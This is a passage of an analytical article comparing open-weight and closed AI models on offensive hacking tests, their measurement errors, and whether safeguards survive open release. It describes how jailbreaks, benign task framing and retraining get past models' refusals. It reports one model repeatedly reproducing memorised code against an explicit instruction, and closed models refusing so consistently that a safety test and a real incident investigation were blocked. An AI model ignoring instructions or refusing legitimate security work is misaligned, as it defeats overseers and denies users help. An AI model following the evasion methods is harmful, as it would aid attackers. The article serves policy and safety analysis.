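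In the completed scenarios, GLM-5.3 used one compromised application to reach services inside the network and built alternative connections to move further. It wrote its own scripts and extraction tools and repaired them when they broke. It also automated remote desktop sessions, in which a user controls one computer from another. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

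Counting a scenario as completed if the model succeeds at least once is generous, as with any pass@*k* score. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another Irregular assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two tests differed, so the results don't give an exact gap, but nine of ten is much higher than three of 13, and the difference is consistent with what AISI found on Zero Energy.

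Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, published its own ranking in August. For the Cyber Weapon Index, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 American and Chinese models. The index is the average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The other measures how far the model gets through an intrusion into a company network, which Booz Allen divides into seven stages:

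1. scanning the network for information
2. getting in
3. establishing a stable presence
4. obtaining passwords or other credentials
5. gaining higher privileges
6. moving to other machines
7. taking control of the domain, the system that manages all the accounts

Each model attempts the intrusion both with and without starting credentials. Booz Allen scores the attempts using records from the network and its machines. Claude Mythos came first, scoring 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the intrusion, which gives it an index of 80.

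Booz Allen reported that only one of the 18 models could carry out the whole attack, but also that four reached the last stage, full control of the domain. The security writer Adrian Sanabria was puzzled by a similar mismatch in a second round of tests, where five models appeared in the charts to reach the objective although only two had passed. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) takes this to mean that a model has to succeed reliably to get full marks. On that reading, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra succeeded reliably, while three other models, including GLM-5.2, succeeded only sometimes.

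That is a surprisingly good result for a model that averaged 11 of 32 steps on The Last Ones. Booz Allen's network may be easier to get through, and a model that starts with valid credentials can skip some of the work. So saying that an open-weight model "completed a full network attack" means little without a description of the network.

Sanabria also criticises the index for leaving out what the attacks cost. Though the method wasn't entirely clear to him, he assumes the models faced no defenders or security controls. Like CAISI's scale, the index reduces different skills to one number.

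Booz Allen argues from its results that the United States must quickly build up AI for both attack and defence. According to Sanabria, it also expects all models to do very well on both tests within six months. Booz Allen sells this kind of work and benefits if governments believe these claims, so its forecast deserves more doubt than its scores, which may well be sound.

### What the ranges leave out

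The December ranges had security software, which The Last Ones lacked. But like the July ranges, they had no penalty for setting off alarms and no active defenders to cut off a compromised machine or change a stolen password.

If each of the 23 steps on Doing Life carried a 5% chance that someone noticed the intruder and locked it out, only 31% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate would fall from three in ten to about one in ten. The 5% is invented, and on a real network some steps are almost silent while others set off alarms at once. A model might also behave more quietly if it had a reason to, but the ranges don't reward stealth, so we can't tell from them whether it would be any good at it.

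They also leave out cloud services, where many companies now keep their email and files. AISI had also made sure that a route existed in both versions of Doing Life. According to Martin, the institute cautioned that neither version "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

But many real victims are not well defended. Sanabria writes that most companies that criminals break into run flat Microsoft networks, where an intruder on one machine can reach most of the others directly. Such a network may be easier to take over than Doing Life, or even The Last Ones with its four subnets. The ranges therefore probably overstate the danger to organisations with a security team monitoring their networks, but not necessarily to a small business without one.

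### Why models stall

The number of steps completed doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the task, though some results offer a hint.

GLM-5.2's runs on The Last Ones look more like a problem with long tasks. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. On AISI's short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6 at every difficulty level. If the two models are equally skilled, GLM-5.2 presumably fell behind because it handled the long task less well. But the next step may have needed a skill that the short tasks don't cover.

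On Doing Life, the failures look more like a lack of skill than like losing track of a long task. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same chance of getting through each step, three successes in ten would imply a chance of about 95% per step, and the average run would end around step 13. The actual average was step 20, so most of the failures must have come late in the attack. Late failures alone would fit either explanation, since a model has more to keep track of as the attack gets longer. But the unfinished runs of both models ended at similar points, on average around step 19 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and step 18 for Mythos 5. Models from two different companies are more likely to meet the same hard step than to lose track at the same place. This reading is tentative, because similar averages can come from very different individual runs.

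Evaluators could test whether a model lacks a skill or struggles with long tasks by starting it at the step where it usually stalls, with an organized summary of everything it has found so far. If it completes the step, it had the skill and was failing because of the length of the task.

The answer matters for misuse because people can make up for a model's poor stamina more easily than for missing skill. A better harness can keep notes and stop a model from repeating itself. Fan and colleagues got much better results on hacking puzzles from an open-weight model by improving only the harness. Even an unskilled criminal can restart a stalled run with a summary of what the model has found. Getting past a step that the model lacks the skill to do takes an expert or a better model.

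## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Two measurements of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models differ by about four months, nearly as long as the lag they are meant to measure. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that the model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly more than any closed model in its comparison, which on its own would mean that open-weight models had caught up. Epoch AI's combined scale put the same model level with closed models from April. Some errors in these tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, some make them look further behind, and a few can do either.

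### Z.ai's own figures

Z.ai's model card compares GLM-5.3 with seven other models. These are the cyber results for five of them:

| Model | Access | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, successes in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
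| Claude Mythos 5 | closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

The cyber figures in Z.ai's Anthropic column are probably Mythos 5's. Z.ai labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek gives the same figures for Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards block high-risk hacking work, so it could hardly have scored 78.0% on ExploitBench with them on. That score is also close to the 76.2% that leading American models averaged with their filters off in the joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

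Z.ai ran CyberGym once over all 1,507 tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, maximum reasoning effort and no time limit. These conditions are generous, and Z.ai doesn't say whether the closed models had the same ones. To prevent cheating, it removed the code's version history, where a model might find the patch, and blocked access to nearly all of the internet.

GLM-5.3 led Mythos 5 by 0.7 points, which would be too small to distinguish from chance even if both models had been tested under identical conditions. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error is about 0.9 points for each score and about 1.3 points for the difference between them.

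On ExploitGym, Z.ai limited the time but adjusted the clock for each model's usual speed, which it took to be 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In six hours of uninterrupted writing, GLM-5.3 can produce about 2.5 million tokens and Kimi K3 about 860,000. GLM-5.3 had 105 successes after two hours, with at most 830,000 tokens, and Kimi K3 had 70 after six hours. Comparing these two results, which allow similar amounts of text, shrinks GLM-5.3's lead from 60 successes to 35. Both comparisons are legitimate, because a slower model gets less done in a fixed time, but a criminal who isn't in a hurry can let it run longer.

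Z.ai's scores hold up well where others have repeated its tests. Its 54.4% on ExploitBench lies between the Japanese institute's 52.1% and CAISI's 61%. The harness might explain why CAISI's score is higher, but the number of tries probably doesn't, because Z.ai's footnotes describe pooling three runs per flaw, much as CAISI did. Z.ai seems to have copied its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from the governments' joint test, since they match to the decimal. That test used a different harness from the one Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, which could exaggerate GLM-5.3's progress a little, but the Japanese institute also found that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score.

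The problem is mostly what Z.ai emphasized. It advertised GLM-5.3 as the state of the art on CyberGym, but two rows of the same table show the model far behind the best closed models at building exploits.

### Tests with no room at the top

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on ExploitGym more than seven times as often as GLM-5.2, yet it led by only 6.4 points on CyberGym. Nearly every recent model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, which is the task in CyberGym, so scores bunch near the top and the gap appears to close.

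The Chinese company Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, in its own vulnerability-hunting system and got 84.0% on CyberGym. Z.ai had published 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. Tencent was promoting its system, but if the result is right, a better harness raised the score by 15 points, twice the gap between the best and worst models in Z.ai's table. The result would also put GLM-5.1, an old open model, ahead of Mythos 5, though nobody believes it is better at hacking in general.

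The highest achievable score on CyberGym may also be lower than its vague task descriptions alone would imply. Epoch AI assumed that about 5% of the descriptions were unusable but suspected that this allowance was too small. The instructions don't make it very clear that a model must use only the flaw described. According to Anthropic, frontier models cause a crash at least 95% of the time if any crash counts, so many of their remaining failures may be working attacks on the wrong bug. The security company depthfirst, which sells in this market, agrees in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that a test can stop being useful well before any model reaches 100%.

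The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is also well below 100%, although no model is near it yet. Its makers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run arbitrary code under the test's default settings. In Z.ai's test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34% of all 869 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 15%. If 65% of the tasks are solvable, the models solved 52% and 23% of those. Counting the impossible tasks makes the gap look smaller. By the rough method used earlier for CTF-Archive, excluding them raises GPT-5.6 Sol's lead from about 184 to about 223 points on CAISI's scale.

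Agents have also been able to pass some tests by taking shortcuts. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes two major fixes made to that benchmark for this reason, both of which lowered agents' success rates. Shortcuts inflate scores, but they distort the gap between open-weight and closed models only if some models take them more often than others.

New tests help for a while, but Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford University's annual AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. By then, Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI were building new hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark in June for finding flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting them.

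### Answers that a model remembers

One way to test whether a model can find flaws is to plant one in a well-known open-source program. But the model may have seen the original program in training. If it can write out the original function from memory, it can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, which is much easier than noticing a mistake in unfamiliar code.

Irregular found this with GLM-5.3. Pogorelec reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the figure doesn't mean that memory solved 80% of the tasks. The model wasn't breaking any rules in those runs. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade it to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

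A model that has memorized a program's original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memorized code is in the model's weights. The comparison doesn't reveal a zero-day in the same program, because the memorized version contains that flaw too. Scores on planted flaws therefore overstate how well a model would find unknown ones.

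Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models. If they rely on memory as much as GLM-5.3 does, all the scores are too high, but the gap between them may be about right. A direct comparison would need the share of successful closed-model runs that used remembered code, which Pogorelec does not report.

However, memory may favour the open model in a lag estimate, because the estimate compares a newer open model with an older closed one. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, and ExploitBench's makers published their first results between the two releases. GLM-5.3's training data could therefore include write-ups of the flaws used in the benchmark that didn't exist when Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, which would make the lag look too short. This is less of a worry for AISI's December tests, which used new networks.

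Tests whose contents stay private offer a rough check. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one language to another. That looks like contamination on the public tests, but the detailed scores are less clear:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
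|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

By the same rough method, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from about 60 points on the public test to about 280 on the private one, PortBench. Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 is about 135 points on both. If GLM-5.2 had simply memorised the public test, it should have fallen further behind both models on PortBench, unless Opus 4.8 had memorised the public test too. The tests also measure different programming skills, and neither measures hacking.

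### Models that decline

When a model refuses a hacking task, the evaluator usually has to record a failure. A model that could solve 70% of a set of tasks but refuses one in five of them at random scores 56%, which makes it look about 105 points weaker on CAISI's scale than it is. Closed models refuse hacking tasks more often than open-weight models do, so refusals make the gap look smaller than it is.

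The Next Web reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. The same article cites SaferAI for the claim that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 therefore can't be based on a completed test.

CAISI avoided most of the problem by testing closed models with their outer filters off. The refusals trained into the models stayed active, so CAISI's scores may slightly understate what these models can do.

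Open models occasionally refuse as well. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

Refusals should be excluded when measuring a model's skill, but they should be counted when estimating what criminals gain from open-weight models, which means testing with safeguards on. If Opus 4.7 refuses someone's request, GLM-5.2 is more useful to that person even if it is less capable.

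### Running someone else's weights

A closed model's developer runs it for evaluators, but evaluators have to set up an open-weight model themselves, and their setup mistakes lower only the open model's score. In the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3, unsuitable settings hid nearly all of the model's ability. A mistake that lowered a score by a tenth would be much harder to notice.

Compressing the weights may also make a model perform worse. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, which can represent 65,536 values. An 8-bit version takes up half as much memory but allows only 256 values, so the weights have to be rounded. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 8 bits. To check that rounding had done no significant damage, it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. Neither resembles an attack of several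 hundred steps, in which small errors have more chances to matter. Still, Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its customers, so CAISI tested what most people would use. People with less hardware may compress a model further. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, and the smaller ones may be worse at hacking than the official scores suggest.

Prompts can also affect scores. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how to format the answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. For ExploitBench, CAISI turned on AutoNudge, a feature that prompts a model to continue when it stops. This probably helps open models, or at least the two that Kang and colleagues studied, which usually stopped long before running out of turns.

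CAISI's token budget for CTF-Archive can't be compared directly with AISI's plain limit of 2.5 million tokens. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per puzzle. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, counts at another 2%. Repeats add up because a harness typically sends the model its notes again at every step. If a model reads the same 100,000 tokens a hundred times, it has read ten million tokens, but only 223,000 count towards the budget. A budget of one million weighted tokens can therefore cover many more actual tokens. Still, budgets don't seem to have determined the result in July, since AISI's open models matched the same closed ones when it allowed them far more tokens.

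AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open models. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then underestimating the length an open model can manage by a fifth, for example, would add roughly a month and a half to its measured lag (4.7 × log₂(1/0.8)).

None of these tests covers models that users have trained further. CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed or with extra training in hacking. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can improve the same base model, although Z.ai has far more skill and computing power than an ordinary user. Published scores are therefore a minimum for what an open-weight model can eventually do. Hugging Face lists only three versions of GLM-5.3 that users have trained further, so for now such improvement by users is mostly a possibility.

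### When the clock starts

GLM-5.3 scored about as well on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. Fable 5, the first stronger model that Anthropic offered to the public, followed on 9 June. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. The lag in exploit building therefore depends on which dates one picks:

| Start of the clock | Until the announcement (14 August) | Until the weights (about 28 August) |
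|---|---|---|
| Restricted preview (7 April) | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |
| Public release (9 June) | 2.2 months | 2.6 months |

The longest of these lags is more than twice the shortest, even though the models and their scores are the same. The time defenders had runs from the restricted preview to the release of the weights, because selected defenders could start using the model in April and attackers could run the weights privately only at the end of August. The public release is a poor starting point for measuring misuse here, since Fable 5's safeguards blocked the work in question. Criminals who couldn't get round those safeguards couldn't use Fable 5 for this work, so for them GLM-5.3 wasn't behind at all.

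A third possible starting point is the day a company first has the model internally. That is the relevant date for comparing the skill of open and closed developers, but outsiders rarely know it. Epoch AI describes an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so Anthropic had a model of that level before 7 April, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Measuring lags from internal dates would lengthen them all, unless open developers hold back finished models for just as long.

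AISI gives only the months of Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, October for the model and November for the weights. Measured from Fable 5's release on 9 June, the lag is 3.7 to 4.7 months if it ends with the model's release and 4.8 to 5.7 months if it ends with the release of the weights. If one group uses the October date and another uses the November date, a reader comparing their figures could mistake the difference for a trend.

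### Which closed model, and how good a match

AISI found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5, but noted that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. A headline that an open model "matches Anthropic's Mythos" is true but can easily suggest that the gap has closed. Martin's article mentions only at the end that newer OpenAI models were already ahead of both. Comparing open models with older closed ones is the right way to measure the lag, but a match doesn't show that open models have caught up.

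One model name can refer to versions with different abilities. Some people argued in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which was true of the early version that evaluators had used for some benchmarks. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at building exploits. Anyone who uses the early version's scores to conclude that an open model has matched "Mythos Preview" will overestimate the open model's ability.

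Small samples make open models' lag behind closed models look too short. Evaluators usually call two models comparable when they can't find a difference, and with few tasks or few runs they often miss a small one. They then count a slightly weaker open model as having caught up.

The measured lag is also imprecise because there are few leading closed models to compare against. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, which gives a lag of four months. If it had done slightly worse, AISI might have matched it to Opus 4.5 and reported a lag of almost seven months. A small difference in skill can therefore change the measured lag by nearly three months.

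Combining many tests reduces noise but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI used about fifteen cyber benchmarks to estimate that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, and the 90% confidence interval still ran from 3 to 13 months. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was 3 months, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

### The errors by size

The table ranks the errors by how much they can distort a careless comparison. The order of the first three is debatable, since any of them can invalidate a test, and the ranking of memorised code is a guess.

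| Source of error | Effect on the apparent gap | Size at worst | What remains in the government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty set-up of an open model | widens it | nearly the whole score | perhaps one or two months |
| Refusals | shrink it | an unfinished test | little, with filters off |
| Saturated tests | shrink it | the whole lag of four to five months | little on the newer tests |
| Few runs and few closed models to match | usually shrink it | about three months | about three months |
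| Choice of dates | either | about two and a half months | two weeks to two months |
| Memorised answers | probably shrink it | unknown | less on new or private tests |
| Developers' own testing | usually shrinks it | a few points | none |
| Compressed weights | widen it | probably small | probably very small |

The government evaluators have dealt with most of the worst problems, but their lag estimates could easily still be off by two or three months. With errors that large, we cannot tell whether open models fell a month further behind or caught up by a month between July and December. Such errors would not explain the larger differences, such as the gap in finished exploits between Kimi K3 and the leading American models in July.

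## Do safeguards survive open release?

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Screening and monitoring work only on servers that Z.ai or another cooperative company runs. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them.

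### What comes with the download

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it when it declines them. This behavior is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. The provider runs the other safeguards separately from the model. A classifier, usually a smaller model, checks requests and answers, and blocks the risky ones. Staff can also search the logs for suspicious patterns across many sessions and ban the accounts involved.

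Many people rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies instead of running the models themselves. These companies can filter and monitor use as strictly as any closed developer, but they don't have to. AISI used outside hosts for its July tests, and safeguards hardly interfered.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's servers | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | yes | yes | until the user removes them |
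| Filters on requests and answers | yes | if the host adds them | if the user adds them |
| Monitoring and bans | yes | if the host bothers | no |
| Fixes after release | yes | if the host updates | if the user updates |
| Hacking data left out of training | yes | yes | until the user trains the skill back in |

Honest users can restore some protection. The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that runs GLM-5.2 for its staff could use Shieldstral to stop an employee from misusing the model, but a criminal has no reason to install it.

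### Models refuse bad intentions more than hacking

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals by sending it 30 requests, each a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as sabotage, building exploits and evading common defences. The model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and that jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, without Z.ai's filters, so the refusals came from the model's training alone.

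CAISI then gave the model ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, and it refused none of them. Ten tasks are too few to show that it never would, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still complete a run of ten without refusing about 6% of the time. CAISI attributes the large difference from the first test to framing, as the 30 requests in that test stated a bad purpose and the exploit tasks didn't.

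The safety nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks. This agrees with CAISI's second test. It seems to contradict the first, but tasks that ask a model to do the work usually don't state a malicious intent.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern more clearly. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Yet when AISI had the same model attack whole simulated networks, Martin reports, AISI wrote that it "did not refuse any of our cyber tasks". AISI didn't have to jailbreak or alter the model.

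Trained refusals therefore mostly stop people who state a malicious purpose. The hacker in Addis Ababa hid his by telling his closed models that he was an authorised tester. This weakness is partly by design. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai designed GLM-5.3's protections to allow bug fixing, security teaching and authorised tests. A model that refused every exploit task would be useless for authorised testing.

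### Getting past a refusal

In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, chose both the attacks and the tests, and had ample opportunity to harden Claude against simple techniques, so the result was likely to favor its own product. But FAR.AI, which doesn't sell a rival model, reports similar figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With their bypass, Struppek and his co-authors raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%, though the typical figure may be lower.

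CAISI's more favorable finding, that GLM-5.2 is moderately robust to public jailbreaks, is harder to reconcile with these results. It concerns an earlier model, and CAISI tried only ready-made jailbreaks, which developers can collect and train against. A model can resist those jailbreaks and still fail against a slightly new one.

All these rates also apply only to attackers who don't modify the weights, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model. According to AISI, anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. If an open developer spent a year making its model's refusals harder to bypass with prompts, it would hinder few people other than those who rent the model from a host.

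### Leaving the ability out

If refusals are easy to lose, a developer could instead try to release a model that doesn't know how to hack. Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company did not want its downloadable models to hack better than any existing model.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text that had gotten into mid-training (a stage between the first long training on text and the final tuning) and to some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

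It then compared the released model with a version that had kept the data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run arbitrary code with the usual protections switched on. The version with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

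The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. By the rough method used earlier for CTF-Archive, that is about 140 points on CAISI's scale, a larger effect than the nine-percentage-point difference suggests. But a user can make up for some of it by running the model more times. If all the tasks were equally hard, the unfiltered version would succeed on about 54% of single attempts and the released one on about 43%, so the released version would need only four or five attempts to do what the unfiltered one did in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the released version would still fail some of them however often it tried.

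Moonshot deserves some credit, as Maier says, for publishing a comparison that developers rarely make. But the benchmark is Moonshot's own, and nobody outside the company can check it. A model that fully exploits four in five recent flaws is also a poor example of restraint. Maier notes that it is still much better at this than Kimi K3.

AISI's December results also suggest that the filter had little effect, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. They don't prove that it had none, because AISI had no unfiltered version to test, and that version might have beaten Mythos 5. The filter may also have missed many of the skills needed for these tests. Moving between machines involves a lot of ordinary administration, such as reading configuration files, logging in remotely and writing scripts, and a developer who wants to sell a good coding model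 will not remove those skills.

Moonshot's stated aim was modest. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule sets no fixed limit on capability. As closed models improve, it lets an open developer publish more capable models a few months later. The rule also counts a closed model as public even when its provider blocks hacking requests, although people could not freely use its hacking ability until somebody published a model that had the ability without the blocks.

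### Training it back in

Moonshot's comparison does not show how easily users could restore what the company removed. The most encouraging research on that question comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models given protections after their main training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

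This suggests that filtering can have a lasting effect if it starts early in training, but Moonshot filtered only the later stages for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model has the same base as Kimi K3, which could already trigger most of the flaws in ExploitBench or go further. A user who wanted the missing skill back would probably be restoring something the model had already learned, which takes less training than teaching it a new subject.

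Filtering training data may also be less suitable for hacking than for biology. A developer loses little by removing material on pathogens, since programming doesn't require it, but writing exploits requires the same knowledge of memory, compilers and debugging as legitimate programming. O'Brien and his colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An attacker working in the gap between a patch's release and its installation could supply the patch itself, along with other relevant material.

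Other researchers have tried to make safeguards hard to remove through tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the model so that the attempts fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that safeguards trained this way survived hundreds of steps of further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested that method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack could defeat both, and warned that a defence can easily look more durable than it is. The models were small, and none of the three studies had a model carry out a long attack on a network, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

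Size offers some protection for now, because further training of a model with nearly three trillion parameters takes far more computing power than most criminals can afford. But if one well-equipped group restored the model's cyber skills and published the result, everyone else could download it. A developer could estimate this risk before release by giving its own engineers a fixed budget and asking them to train the skills back in. The public would learn more from that test than from a second benchmark score.

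### Closed safeguards fail too

Defenders of open models reply that critics are comparing them with an ideal, because criminals also get help from closed models. They have good evidence. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, and the hacker in Addis Ababa ran more than a thousand sessions on Claude and GPT with only a handful of interruptions.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a harder test of Anthropic's models than the one Anthropic described for GLM-5.3. The test used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Each apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. All three models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed disguises, which hide a request the same way every time, almost never worked. Most of the successes came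 from adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt and retry after each refusal.

This fits Anthropic's own result surprisingly well. Simple techniques fail against Claude, as Fasano and colleagues say, but a persistent attacker still sometimes succeeds. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful answers, and that the industry has no agreed way to grade them. It has proposed a grading system and invites security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks they find in Fable 5.

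The provider's control also makes the most difference against persistent attackers. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 attempts in 100. Someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the provider bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and leaves more evidence. On a private copy of the model, the attacker can make ten thousand attempts unnoticed.

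Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that in each case it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Such reports can include only the people a provider caught, so they don't show what share of misuse the provider stops. The Addis Ababa case suggests that this share was not high for a patient user in early 2026.

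### The defenders who get turned away

A provider can make its safeguards stricter, but then they block more legitimate users. SaferAI could not finish a test meant to measure risk because Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently. When Hugging Face investigated a real intrusion, closed models' filters blocked its questions, and it turned to an open model.

If criminals send only a small share of hacking-related requests, even an accurate filter can block mostly honest ones. For example, if criminals sent 100 of every 100,000 such requests, and a filter blocked 95% of those and 5% of the others, it would block 95 criminal requests and 4,995 honest ones. About 98% of the blocked requests would be honest. These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well a filter can separate the two groups, since a thief and a hired security tester often type the same thing.

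Some restrictions apply to legitimate and malicious users alike. According to Martin, Anthropic said on 8 December that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Criminals would like to do that work, but so would cryptographers who look for weaknesses in a new method before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly get round the problem by restricting some models to organisations that register and identify themselves. This suits a bank with a security department better than a volunteer who maintains an image library. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues maintainers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed developers shouldn't control those tools.

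Removing the skill from an open model also makes it less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But those organisations are also affected by the filter that made Kimi K3.1 Pro fail twice as many exploit tasks, and Moonshot can't remove it for organisations it trusts without giving them a different model.

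## Do higher scores mean more real attacks?

Chinese state-linked hacking groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open-weight models, according to research by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 summarised in OODAloop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. This suggests that open models lead to more attacks, but the groups may also have become busier for other reasons.

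The finding is also weak evidence that higher benchmark scores lead to more attacks. The groups used the models for routine work such as scouting targets, as well as for writing malicious software, and CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) describes the users as experienced operators. TeamT5's research appeared before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight hacking model of the summer, so that model can't have caused the increase. Whether a better model causes more attacks depends on what was limiting the attackers.

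### From a score to a harm

Suppose an extortionist wants to lock a company's files and demand a ransom. Benchmarks test whether a model can find a flaw, build an exploit and move through a network. The extortionist needs several other things too, and a more capable model helps with only some of them:

| What the attacker needs | Does a more capable model help? |
|---|---|
| Access to a willing model | No, but open weights do, because users need no account and can remove refusals |
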